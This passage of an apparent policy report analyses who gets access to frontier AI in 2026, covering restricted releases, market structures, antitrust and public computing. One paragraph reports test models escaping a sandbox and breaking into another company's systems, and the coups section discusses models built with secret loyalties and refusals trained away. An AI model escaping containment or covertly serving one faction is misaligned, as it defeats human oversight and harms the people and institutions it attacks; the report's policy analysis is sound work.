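John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech organisation, complained that nobody knows how the government picks the companies or why it excludes the rest, and said this raises questions about the rule of law. Officials could in principle reward friendly companies and punish critics. This risk is plausible because a federal judge found that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic in their separate dispute.

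It is reasonable to keep the list of approved organisations secret, since spies could use it to choose whose accounts to steal. This doesn't justify hiding the criteria for approval. A company that knew the criteria could apply, improve its security or challenge a refusal.

Two weeks without GPT-5.6 probably did most businesses little harm. The harm would be greater if the same organisations got every new model first, because they would always be a little ahead of their competitors, and a start-up would have no obvious way to get the same early access. Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official, worried that the longer American companies go without a system for wide releases, the more likely China is to catch up.

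### Releases since the summer

OpenAI used a staggered release again for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Organisations in its Daybreak Access programme got the model first, and paying customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of trusted testers could use its strongest hacking abilities. Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this rating means the model can find unknown flaws and develop attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Altman apologised to frustrated users for the wait, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

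Google, too, had given only selected users access to Gemini 4 Carbon when the model took first place on the Artificial Analysis index on 28 October.

Anthropic has widened access to its Mythos models. In September it offered Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in the life sciences as well as cybersecurity. On 6 October it replaced the Glasswing arrangement with an expanded Cyber Verification Program, in which security professionals apply for one of three levels of access. All three include Mythos 5.1 and are meant to include later models, so they should cover Mythos 5.2, released in November. Glasswing members moved to the Specialized Access level.

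An application process is fairer than a list of invited partners, because a small security firm can ask to join without knowing anybody at Anthropic. How fair it is depends on how many applicants Anthropic rejects and whether it tells them why.

### The gap between internal and public models

No developer seems to publish regular measurements of how far its internal models are ahead of its public ones. In the best-documented case, Anthropic and its partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks when Anthropic announced it on 7 April. The public got Fable 5, a model of the same class, 63 days after the announcement, so the full delay was probably around three months. OpenAI had a version of Astra at least a month before its release, because it stopped to add safety tests when it realised how good the model might be at hacking.

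A three-month delay may not be typical. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because its safeguards weren't ready, and a model that raised no such concerns could be released sooner. But a developer might keep a model internal for much longer if it was especially useful for AI research.

AI developers get far more use out of their models than customers do. Anthropic, for instance, spends most of its compute budget on its own work. Even on the day a model becomes public, its developer can run many more copies than almost any customer could afford.

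A model can affect outsiders even when a company keeps it internal. In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI paused some of its development for two weeks, according to Gulf News' *New GPT-6 Astra model promises powerful automation with tighter safeguards*. It now isolates GPT-6 Astra and similar models more strictly, monitors everything they do, and requires them to pass alignment tests before staff can use them.

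The American arrangements deal mainly with models that a developer intends to release. Under Trump's order, the government's 30 days of early access come before the developer shares a model with other trusted partners. A developer can ask for an assessment sooner, but if it never plans to share a model, there is no release date to set when the 30 days begin. Anthropic's promise of early access also applies to testing before a broad release. A developer could therefore use its strongest model for research for months before any government evaluator saw it.

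## What each market structure would mean for access

The restrictions of 2026 were exceptions, since developers still sell most of their models to anyone who pays. But a developer whose AI can do all the work of an accountancy firm could stop selling the AI and sell accountancy instead, in competition with its former customers. Whether this would be profitable depends largely on how many other developers have a similar model.

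### Selling a model or keeping it

Share trading gives developers the clearest reason to keep a model to themselves. If two firms use the same program to find underpriced shares, each firm's purchases push up the prices the other pays, so together they earn less than one would alone. *How the AI labs make profit maybe eventually* suggests that the program's total value is inversely proportional to the number of firms using it. A program worth $100 million a year to one firm would then be worth a combined $50 million to two, or $25 million each. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* applies similar reasoning more widely, arguing that frontier developers may do better to keep their best models and sell products built with them.

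Suppose a developer could earn $100 million a year by running its own accountancy firms, or $70 million by selling access to existing ones. Selling access earns less because the developer can't tell exactly how much each customer would pay, and because customers might train copies on the model's answers. Without a rival, the developer keeps the model to itself. The table shows its yearly profit, in millions of dollars, once a rival has a similar model.

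| | Rival keeps its model | Rival sells access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer keeps its model | 40 | 15 |
| Developer sells access | 55 | 20 |

The developer earns more by selling in both columns. If the rival keeps its model, the developer can collect fees from every accountancy firm that wants to survive. If the rival sells, those firms get the AI anyway, and a developer that holds back loses the fees. So both sell and earn 20 each, although they would earn 40 if neither did.

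Two developers could perhaps avoid this without a secret agreement. A developer that starts selling gains 15 in the first year, but once its rival follows, it earns 20 less every year than if both had held back. Two patient developers might therefore both keep their models to themselves. Ten developers would find this much harder, because any one of them could start selling or publish its model's weights.

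A developer with a monopoly may still choose to sell access to its AI. Hospitals, for example, have licences, patients and staff that the developer would need years to acquire. If running its own hospitals would earn it $100 million and selling to existing ones would earn $130 million, it will sell. A developer is most likely to withhold access in trading, software and research, where it needs little besides the model and the chips to run it.

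### A few companies

If three or four companies have comparable models, almost anyone who can pay will probably get access on ordinary commercial terms. A customer that loses its account with one company can go to another. But a government can still cut the customer off from all of them if it has power over every company, as the United States does over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

#### Companies that build on someone else's model

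Application companies are in a weaker position because their supplier may also be their competitor. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) warns that a developer could give its own applications full access and give its rivals worse service or none.

Suppose a developer earns $10 a month on each user of an independent coding tool that runs on its model, and $30 on each user of its own tool. If it slows down the independent tool until 100 users leave, it loses $1,000 a month in fees. It gains $1,200 if 40 of them switch to its own tool, but only $900 if 30 do. Slowing down the independent tool is therefore profitable if more than a third of the departing users switch to the developer's own tool.

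*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) formally models this trade-off. The incentive to discriminate grows with the profit on the developer's own application, and shrinks if the developer charges more for access or if rivals are quick to leave when service gets worse. A developer can slow down rivals' requests, have its own assistant send work to its own tools, or reserve a stronger model for chosen partners. It may also treat everyone equally at first and discriminate once moving to another supplier has become expensive.

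Besanson also estimates how much better the service for a developer's own application would be, on a scale from 0 to 1, and gets 0.27 for Google. But the paper's formula can't give more than about 0.08 with the values it lists for Google, so these estimates deserve little weight. There also isn't much evidence of discrimination yet. In April, Anthropic's Claude Code had 54% of the market for AI programming tools and competed with tools that ran on Anthropic's models. Besanson found no public evidence that Anthropic was favouring Claude Code.

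Application companies can also lose out without sabotage. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) studies two companies that pay a developer to adapt its model with their data and pay again each time they use it. Legal assistants from Harvey and Thomson Reuters work this way. As compute gets cheaper, the developer and the final customers gain, but the application companies may earn less.

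If an AI developer and an application company merge, users may gain or lose. In the economic model by Xu and colleagues, the application company no longer pays a licence fee, so it puts more work into adapting the developer's AI model. However, it can't switch when another developer releases an AI model that is easier to adapt.

The best protection against foreclosure is software that lets an application switch between models. Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, think such software has made switching very easy. They expect developers to respond by selling products that are harder to leave because they store a company's documents, past conversations and working methods. An AI "digital worker" that had learned a company's unwritten habits might be almost impossible to replace. Customers would still have several suppliers, but switching would get more expensive every year.

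#### Different prices for different customers

Price discrimination, which means charging customers different prices for reasons other than cost, can give more people access. Suppose it costs $10 a month to serve each customer, and 100 businesses would each pay up to $100 a month and 100 schools up to $20. If the developer has to set a single price, its monthly profit is $9,000 at $100 and only $2,000 at $20, so it charges $100 and the schools go without. If it can charge businesses $100 and schools $20, its profit rises to $10,000, the schools get access, and the businesses pay no more than before.

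Price discrimination can also raise prices without widening access. If the schools would pay $60, the seller's best single price is $60, which earns $10,000 and serves everyone. Charging schools $60 and businesses $100 would earn $14,000, but each business would pay $40 more and nobody would gain access. Discrimination therefore helps access only when a single price would have excluded somebody.

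Developers can fairly easily charge customers different prices, because they can see how much each customer uses and offer weaker models or slower service to those who pay less. A developer with several competitors has less room to overcharge anyone.

### One leader

A single leader would decide which uses of its model to sell and which to keep for itself. Customers it refused would have to use older or weaker models. The leader, or any government able to give it orders, could cut anyone off.

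Even a monopolist that sells to everyone tends to sell too little. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models a monopolist that uses the same mix of inputs as competing AI firms would, but produces less AI. Unlike a small competitor, the monopolist takes into account that producing more would change wages across the economy, which would affect its own profit.

The leader's fees would also affect who could afford access. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, find that a monopolist typically charges for both access and each use. Suppose it charges $10,000 a year for access and $2 per job. A chain of shops with 100,000 jobs a year pays a total of $2.10 per job, while a bakery with 500 jobs pays $22. The usage fee raises prices for the customers of every firm that uses AI, and the access fee keeps small firms out. If a regulator caps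 only one fee, the monopolist collects more through the other.

Athey and Scott Morton also identify a "double harm" to the workers AI displaces. Their wages fall when firms adopt cheap AI, and if the monopolist then raises its fees, the goods they buy become more expensive. The monopolist can only raise its fees so far, because firms will go back to hiring people if AI costs too much.

### A state project

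In a state project, military and intelligence agencies would probably get access first, followed by approved contractors and allied governments. Officials would set terms such as security clearance, secrecy or political cooperation, and money might matter less. The government could cut anyone off, and a company that lost access would have no equally good supplier to switch to.

If a government builds transformative AI, the public might get a weaker version. The American military built GPS and let civilians use it free, but deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000. GPS also shows that a state project can serve far more people than a company that charges for access. But an extra GPS user costs the government nothing, whereas every AI user needs chips that an agency might want for itself.

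### Many developers

With many comparable developers, competition would push prices close to the cost of running the models, and no single developer could deny access to anyone. A user who had downloaded a model's weights wouldn't need a developer. But judging by Akimitsu's supply-chain figures, a state that restricted chips or materials could still cut off many users at once.

Cheap models also don't guarantee cheap access if chips are scarce. Suppose the world's chips can supply 100 million hours of AI work a month at a running cost of $1 an hour. Banks want 60 million hours and would pay up to $50 an hour, software firms want 40 million at up to $20, and schools want 50 million at up to $5. The banks and software firms use all the capacity, the price settles between $5 and $20, and the schools get nothing. This would be true even with fifty competing developers, since none could serve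 the schools without turning away someone willing to pay more. If capacity grew to 150 million hours, the price would have to fall to $5 or less to fill it, and the schools would get their hours.

Narayanan and Kapur expect the current scarcity to end as companies build more data centres and improve their algorithms. But cheaper AI attracts new uses. If demand grows as fast as capacity, users with little money could continue to be served last for years.

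### Gahntz's four scenarios

*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) divides the possibilities differently, by how interchangeable models will become and how much capital it will take to build a competitive one.

| Scenario | Interchangeable models? | Capital needed | Who gains, besides compute and chip providers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Application companies and distributors |
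| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Infrastructure owners, with an opening for application companies |
| Specialized Frontiers | Only for general work | Low | Firms with private data and expertise in a field |
| Big AI | No | High | Frontier developers |

Generic AI resembles the market for medicines after their patents expire, and Brent Crude AI resembles the oil market, where the product is standard but drilling is expensive. A market with only a few companies could therefore be either Brent Crude AI or Big AI. Buyers would have much more power in Brent Crude AI because they could easily switch suppliers. According to Gahntz, only Big AI would justify frontier developers' current valuations. None of the four scenarios describes a state project.

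*The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (Kshirsagar and Chen, January 2026) argued that models were already becoming interchangeable and that competition was moving to applications. One reason it gave was that model capabilities were levelling off, which looks wrong after the past year's progress. Its other reason, that open-weight models are approaching the quality of closed ones, has held up better.

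#### Whether chip and compute providers always win

Gahntz concludes that compute and chip providers win in all four scenarios. This is plausible while chips are in short supply, because every developer needs them whether or not its own model sells well.

A glut would change that. Suppose a chip and its share of a data centre cost $40,000. To recover this over six years, the owner has to earn about 76 cents an hour, even if the chip is never idle:

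$40,000 ÷ (6 × 8,760 hours) ≈ $0.76.

Electricity and upkeep might add 20 cents. Once the owner has paid for the chip, renting it out for anything above 20 cents is better than leaving it idle. If too many owners compete for too few customers, the rent can fall towards 20 cents, and the owners lose most of their investment.

Something similar happened to telecommunications companies. Marciniak (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that American companies' capital spending rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then fell to $49 billion in 2002. WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt, but demand for digital communication kept growing.

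Narayanan and Kapur compared six industries that required heavy investment in infrastructure and found that only cloud computing and chipmaking kept high profits. Cloud companies made it expensive for customers to leave, and the chipmaker TSMC had almost no competition for the most advanced chips. This partly supports Gahntz, but it also suggests that a glut would affect compute providers very differently. TSMC would lose orders but keep its strong position. Amazon and Microsoft could rely on other cloud services. Companies that mainly rent out AI chips could go bankrupt, while schools and small firms would get much cheaper access.

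### Countries without a frontier developer

Most countries depend on others for models, cloud services and chips. Less than a fifth of the AI compute that Epoch AI counts is outside the United States and China. That remainder is spread unevenly because data centres cluster where there is land, power and good network connections.

Hosting data centres doesn't by itself give a country control over access. Data centres used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024, but an American cloud company's customers in Dublin depend on that company's terms and on American law. Permits give a host country some bargaining power. In 2024 a Chilean court partly annulled the approval of a Google data centre, ruling that the environmental assessment had to consider how climate change would affect a local source of groundwater. Google withdrew the design. A government could ask for guaranteed computing time in return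 for land and electricity, though companies could often go elsewhere.

In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), Marciniak describes the power of such suppliers as a form of private governance. They can use their terms of service to decide what research people may do with a model and when to suspend an account. The risk is greatest when people need the service, can't easily replace the supplier, don't know how it makes decisions and have nowhere to appeal. A European hospital that depends on a single American model could be in this position.

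#### Money that leaves the country

Countries without developers also have to pay for imported AI. Suppose a firm replaces $100,000 of local wages with AI that costs $60,000 and produces the same output. The firm saves $40,000, but $60,000 that used to stay in the country now leaves it. The country as a whole gains only if the displaced workers produce more than $60,000 elsewhere. If they produce $50,000, it loses $10,000. If competition had pushed the AI fee down to $20,000, it would gain $30,000. Whether a country benefits from AI can therefore depend on market structure.

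The loss could be larger if foreign AI companies replaced local firms completely. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) distinguishes AI that a company uses from AI that takes the company's place. In the second case, the foreign owner takes all the income of the displaced firm, not just a fee. The paper doesn't yet model this, but calls it the most important extension to make.

#### What open-weight models can and can't fix

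Open-weight models remove some of this dependence, because no foreign company can withdraw a copy that a hospital has downloaded. Local researchers can also adapt the model to their own language.

But the hospital still needs chips and, eventually, a newer model from abroad. A country that adopts Chinese models may only exchange one dependence for another. Similarly, Gahntz argues that in Generic AI, Europe's lack of frontier developers would no longer matter much, but European AI would still run on hyperscalers' infrastructure and foreign hardware.

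Gahntz thinks Specialized Frontiers would suit Europe best, because European manufacturers have data and expertise that would be hard to copy. A country without such industries would probably do better in Generic AI, where it could buy good models cheaply from many suppliers.

### Exclusive access as political power

Korinek and Vipra warn that concentration in the market for transformative AI could lead to an unprecedented accumulation of power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue more specifically that a small group with exclusive access to very capable AI could seize control of a country. Davidson also discussed this argument in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

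The argument starts from the premise that seizing power has always required many people's cooperation, because soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the government running. History supports this premise well. In August 1991, for example, an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup failed within days.

It then assumes that AI could do enough of these people's work. AI systems might plan operations, watch opponents, attack computer networks and eventually control armed drones or robots. This assumption is much less certain. Current AI can already help with planning and hacking, but armies still consist of human soldiers, and a group that controlled only software would have trouble occupying a capital.

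The AI would also have to obey. Developers train models to refuse to help with serious crimes, and a model that reliably refused to help with a coup would be a new obstacle. But whoever controls the weights can usually train the refusals away. Davidson and his co-authors also worry that somebody could build secret loyalties into a model, so that it appeared to serve everyone while working for one person.

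Finally, the group would have to keep others from getting comparable AI for long enough to succeed. If courts, legislators, journalists and rival companies had similar systems, they might detect the plot or defend themselves. Market structure matters most for this condition. A group inside one of four closely matched companies would have perhaps a few months, and its rivals could respond with AI almost as good. A group inside a runaway leader or a state project could have years, and in a state project it might also command the army.

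*Mythos and AI enabled coups* applies this argument to Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos. It warns that strong hacking abilities reduce the number of people needed to disrupt a country, and that the release gave privileged access to companies that run some of the country's most important computer systems. The first point is reasonable, but dozens of companies with competing interests would find it hard to conspire, and each could use the model to defend itself against the others. Anthropic's sole access in the weeks before the announcement is a better example of the danger.

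### The danger of wide access

The main argument against giving everyone access is that some people will use powerful models to do great harm. Suppose one person in ten million would use a model to try to kill thousands of people. We would expect 0.01 such people among 100,000 employees of approved organisations, and 100 among a billion users. A single successful attempt could be a catastrophe, so small differences in who gets access matter a great deal.

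Supporters of wide access reply that most people can use a model without getting its dangerous abilities. A company that runs the model on its own computers can block suspicious requests and close accounts. Developers behind the leaders will probably have similar models within a year, so restrictions only delay the spread of dangerous abilities, and defenders need access to prepare in the meantime. Powerful organisations can also misuse AI, and they can run far more copies of it than a lone attacker.

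People who favour restrictions can answer that filters sometimes fail, and that nobody can recall an open model's weights once users have removed its safeguards. Restricting access can also gain valuable time. Software companies can often repair a flaw within days, but a new disease could spread around the world before anyone had made enough vaccine. The case for restricting access is therefore stronger for biological weapons than for most hacking.

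Giving a few dozen independent organisations access to powerful AI might be enough to stop one group from using it to take over, while the risk from lone attackers becomes serious when thousands or millions of strangers have access. Davidson and his co-authors recommend sharing powerful AI with several independent institutions, which would reduce the danger of a coup without giving everyone dangerous abilities.

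That compromise has an economic drawback, because firms outside the group would have to compete using weaker models. It also depends on who chooses the institutions. If one company or one president picked all of them, they might not be very independent, even if there were many of them.

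## Competition law, public computing and other means of widening access

A government can help more people benefit from powerful AI without building it, using policies that each address a different obstacle. It can stop companies from buying up or shutting out their rivals, give customers rights against their suppliers, pay for public computing, or collect some of the profits and share them out.

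### Merger review and the deals that avoid it

Competition authorities review mergers to stop companies from buying control of a market. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), thinks the main danger in AI lies in the supply of inputs. In August 2026 he worried that monopolies in chips, energy or construction would squeeze AI developers, or that somebody would buy a chokepoint in the supply chain, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He was less worried about competition between developers of language models, which he called "pretty ferocious", pointing to their almost weekly releases.

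Akimitsu's figures support his argument about inputs, since memory and packaging are much more concentrated than models. Ferguson's claim that the cost of building a competitive model seems to be falling is weaker, because it is true only for models behind the frontier.

Large technology companies have mostly taken minority stakes in AI developers, or hired a start-up's staff and licensed its technology, rather than buying developers outright. Companies often don't have to notify competition authorities of a hiring deal, because no voting shares or productive assets change hands (Mayer Brown, *Antitrust At Scale*, 2026).

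The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has the most experience with such deals. It can review a deal that gives one company "material influence" over another if the target is large enough or competes with the buyer. A company may have material influence with far less than half the shares. The CMA decided five AI cases in 2024 and 2025.

| Deal | Decision | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
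| Microsoft and Mistral AI | No power to review | The investment was too small to give Microsoft influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection AI | Reviewed and cleared | Inflection was a weak competitor |
| Amazon and Anthropic | No power to review | Anthropic's British business was too small |
| Google and Anthropic | No power to review | Google had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | No power to review | Microsoft had had influence since 2019, but this had not grown into control |

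The CMA could therefore review the hiring of Inflection's staff but not stakes worth billions of dollars. Stakes are difficult to review because, as the OpenAI case shows, an investor's influence can grow a little with every contract without ever reaching a point that counts as a merger.

American authorities have not acted against any hiring deal so far, but Ferguson said in January that the FTC was examining whether companies design such deals to avoid notification.

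Merger rules based on turnover miss important young companies. In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, a website where developers publish and download open-weight models. The price is 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue of $150 million. EU regulators would normally review such a purchase only if at least two of the companies each had turnover above €250 million in the EU (Bologa, 2026, *AI Antitrust*). Nvidia has challenged the EU's review of its purchase of Run:ai, another company below the threshold, and a European court is due to rule this month.

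Stricter merger review could also discourage new start-ups, because investors fund them partly in the hope that a larger company will buy them. If an authority blocks a deal, the start-up remains a competitor only if it can pay for its next model.

### Cases against dominant companies

Authorities can also act against a company that is already dominant. The US Department of Justice has been investigating Nvidia since the Biden administration. It is examining whether Nvidia offered more AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and its Groq processors, according to Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?*. If it did, a developer short of chips would have had a reason to buy Nvidia's other products even when a competitor's were better. The department has also asked whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of an important distribution channel.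 Nvidia says Hugging Face will keep working with other chipmakers, and the department hasn't accused Nvidia of breaking the law. The FTC is reportedly investigating Arm, which licenses processor designs to companies it now competes with in data-centre chips.

The two American cases against Google have got much further, and in both the judge refused to break up the company. In September 2025 the judge in the search case banned exclusive distribution deals for Google's search engine and its Gemini assistant, and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. A year later, the judge in the advertising case declined to make Google sell its ad exchange and imposed rules on its conduct instead, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). The ban on exclusive deals should help rival assistants get onto new phones, but it doesn't help developers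 who can't get chips.

These cases are also slow. The government sued Google over search in October 2020, and the appeals are still pending. A case that began today and took as long would end after 2032, about two years after the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system.

The European Union tries to save time by setting rules for large platforms in advance, under its Digital Markets Act. In November 2025, the European Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should come under these rules. A month later, it opened an ordinary competition case against Meta for keeping rival AI assistants off WhatsApp. Within weeks, Italy's competition authority issued a temporary order requiring Meta to suspend that policy, so competition law can be quick when authorities use such orders.

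#### Suppliers beyond its reach

American and European authorities can pursue a foreign company whose conduct affects their markets, but they have little power over foreign governments. In 2005 American buyers sued Chinese makers of vitamin C for fixing prices, and a jury verdict in 2013 led to damages of about $147 million. In 2021 an appeals court threw the case out because Chinese law had required the companies to coordinate. The same defence could protect a Chinese gallium producer that refused to export because its government had told it not to.

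American competition law also doesn't apply to the US government, as the Supreme Court confirmed in a 2004 case about the Postal Service, so it wouldn't cover a government project that kept the best AI for its own agencies. Even where a court has jurisdiction, as it might over the lithography company ASML, fining the only supplier wouldn't create a second one.

### When rivals cooperate on safety

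Competition law may also hinder cooperation that would make AI safer. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements under the "rule of reason", but treat a few kinds as automatically illegal, including agreements between competitors to limit output.

#### Shared safety rules

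Exchanging technical information about threats carries little antitrust risk. The Department of Justice and the FTC said this about cybersecurity threats in 2014, and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests the same approach for model flaws, misuse and incidents. Discussing release dates, training budgets or planned capabilities is much riskier.

Common standards fall in between. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* warns that a developer that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model reaches the market. Companies can also be penalised for agreeing to do too little. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* recounts that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on emissions technology and agreed not to do better than the law required. Any shared AI standard should therefore be a minimum that each developer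 is free to exceed.

#### A joint slowdown

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, examines a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. If a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop developing similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how the companies commit themselves:

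- If each company decides alone whether to pause, there is no agreement and little risk.
- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still stops another's work.
- If they all sign a formal agreement to pause, a court might condemn it automatically as a limit on output.

Unfortunately, the commitments and checks that would make a pause credible also help to prove that the companies made an agreement.

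Safety may not be a valid defence for agreements that restrict competition. In 1978 an engineers' association told the US Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because cheap engineering endangered the public. The court called this justification "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, disagrees in the case of AI, arguing that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the end and that the law protects restrictions that are part of a legitimate collaboration. No court has tested his argument in a case involving a frontier developer.

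On 18 September 2026, within about a week of Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division. They claim that an agreement to slow down makes their subscriptions less valuable, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The companies' public support for a slowdown is weak evidence of an agreement, since each could still do as it liked. But the damages could be large because successful plaintiffs get three times their losses. If 50 million people each lost $2 a month for a year, the loss would be $1.2 billion and the damages $3.6 billion.

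#### Project Glasswing

An article in ProMarket argued in April that Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, could also break Section 1. According to AI Central, the project's members, several of which compete with one another, shared sensitive technical information.

The case looks fairly weak. A company can generally choose its customers, and Anthropic could point to real security benefits. The case would be much stronger if members had agreed among themselves to keep competitors out, but nobody has produced evidence of that. Anthropic's later move to an application process also makes it harder to argue that any exclusion was deliberate.

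#### Proposals for legal protection

Amodei wanted a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety discussions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he conceded that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company was already discussing safety with Anthropic and Google and saw no need for a waiver. FTC chair Ferguson told an audience in September that companies asking for both new regulation and an antitrust exemption set off his "alarm bells", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

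Most of the experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the authorities. The government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. One proposed replacement, from ICLE, would protect joint research by companies with a market share of up to 25%. If that limit applied to the companies' combined share, it would probably exclude any two of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

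A company can also describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. A favourable answer offers some reassurance, but it doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state governments. An existing law on joint research limits damages against ventures that register in advance, though Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that such laws offer only partial protection.

Even official encouragement may not protect companies that cooperate from competition law. The companies that signed September's voluntary White House accord agreed to meet regularly to develop industry standards, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. But the Supreme Court decided in 1940 that approval from officials does not excuse price-fixing.

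Guidance would probably be enough to let companies share test results and warnings. For a joint slowdown, Felstead's cleanest solution is a law requiring every frontier developer to stop at defined thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. The law would also put elected officials in charge of the thresholds, which partly answers the complaint that a few companies would be writing the rules for everyone.

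### Rights to switch and to equal treatment

Some customers have a choice of suppliers but can't easily leave their current one. The EU's Data Act has given cloud customers a right to switch providers since September 2025, usually with no more than two months' notice. From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge for switching. If the charge would have been 5 cents per gigabyte, a company with a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) would save $50,000.

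Customers who switch cloud providers have to rewrite software and retrain staff, and many have promised to spend a certain amount with their current provider. These obstacles are often larger than the fees for moving data. Anthropic's purchase commitments to Amazon and Google, for example, would tie it to them even if moving its data were free.

Interoperability rules require different companies' products to work together, so that a small developer's assistant could, for example, control the same phone functions as Google's. These rules are hard to enforce because the dominant company controls the technical details. Mayer Brown counts 56 formal interoperability requests to one mobile platform under the Digital Markets Act, none of which had led to a working solution.

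A non-discrimination duty would bar developers from favouring their own products over those of customers they compete with. A developer with its own coding tool would have to offer makers of independent tools the same model, at the same speed and price. American law generally imposes no such duty, so legislators would have to create one. A duty that covered only the treatment of outside customers would leave a large loophole, because a developer could comply by selling its best model to none of them while using it in its own products.

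Vipra and Korinek combine several of these ideas in a two-part proposal. Regulators should first keep the market contestable, meaning newcomers have a realistic chance of entering. They should watch for prices set below cost to drive out rivals, lobbying meant to keep newcomers out, and developers that expand into their suppliers' or customers' markets. If a few developers dominate anyway, regulators should treat them somewhat like electricity companies, requiring reasonable prices, equal access and standards for safety, privacy and reliability.

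The usual way to regulate a utility's prices is to let it earn

allowed revenue = running costs + permitted return × capital invested.

Under utility-style price regulation, a developer with running costs of $20 billion, $100 billion of capital and a permitted return of 10% could collect $30 billion in revenue, or $3 per unit if it sold ten billion units of AI work. Another $50 billion of chips would raise its allowed revenue by $5 billion. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson pointed out in 1962 that a company regulated this way has a reason to invest too much whenever the permitted return exceeds its cost of capital, which for a frontier developer would mean buying even more chips. Utility regulation also works best for a product that hardly changes, and the best AI model often changes within weeks. Equal access and safety standards therefore look more practical for now than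 price controls.

### Public computing

Public computing programmes help people who can't afford the chips they need. The United States started a pilot of its National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024, in which government agencies and companies offer researchers computing time, data and models. The EU gives researchers and businesses access to public supercomputers through its AI factories, and plans to build up to five much larger gigafactories with private partners. India's government, through its IndiaAI Mission, pays part of the cost of renting chips from private providers.

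The next table compares their approximate size with the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI was using in December 2025.

| Programme | Chips | Share of OpenAI's compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NAIRR pilot, at its launch | About 5,000 H100-equivalents | 0.3% |
| JUPITER, a German supercomputer used as an AI factory | About 24,000 | 1.4% |
| IndiaAI, late 2025 | About 38,000 of various types | At most about 2% |
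| One planned EU gigafactory | About 100,000 | 6–15% |
| Five planned EU gigafactories | About 500,000 | 29–74% |

The ranges for the gigafactories depend on whether each chip is counted as one H100 or as two and a half. If OpenAI keeps growing at its recent pace, all the shares will shrink quickly unless the programmes grow too.

How a programme divides its chips also affects what its users can train. If 500 projects shared NAIRR's 5,000 chips equally, each would have ten and would need about 125 years to complete a training run of 11 million chip-hours. India gave one developer, Sarvam AI, 4,096 H100s for six months, or about 18 million chip-hours, which is enough to train a model on roughly the scale of GPT-4.

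Neither approach will produce a frontier model, but ten chips are enough for a university group to test models for dangerous behaviour or adapt an open-weight model to a local language. IndiaAI has charged about 65 rupees (roughly 75 cents) per chip-hour, around a third of the $2.25 market price for an H100 given earlier.

In an economic model by Qian and colleagues, subsidising the compute that companies use to adapt an AI model benefits final customers only when compute and data preparation are already fairly cheap. When these costs are high, making application companies compete on price helps customers more. When they are low, price competition can leave customers worse off, because companies with thinner margins spend less on improving their products. Making companies compete on quality always helps customers. Subsidies may therefore become more useful as chips get cheaper.

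The more basic objection is that public money doesn't create chips when factories are already working at full capacity. A government that buys 100,000 chips mostly takes them from other buyers and pushes up the price. This may still be worthwhile if the government wants schools and researchers to have chips that would otherwise have gone to banks. Over time, dependable public orders could encourage suppliers to expand.

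### Sharing the gains

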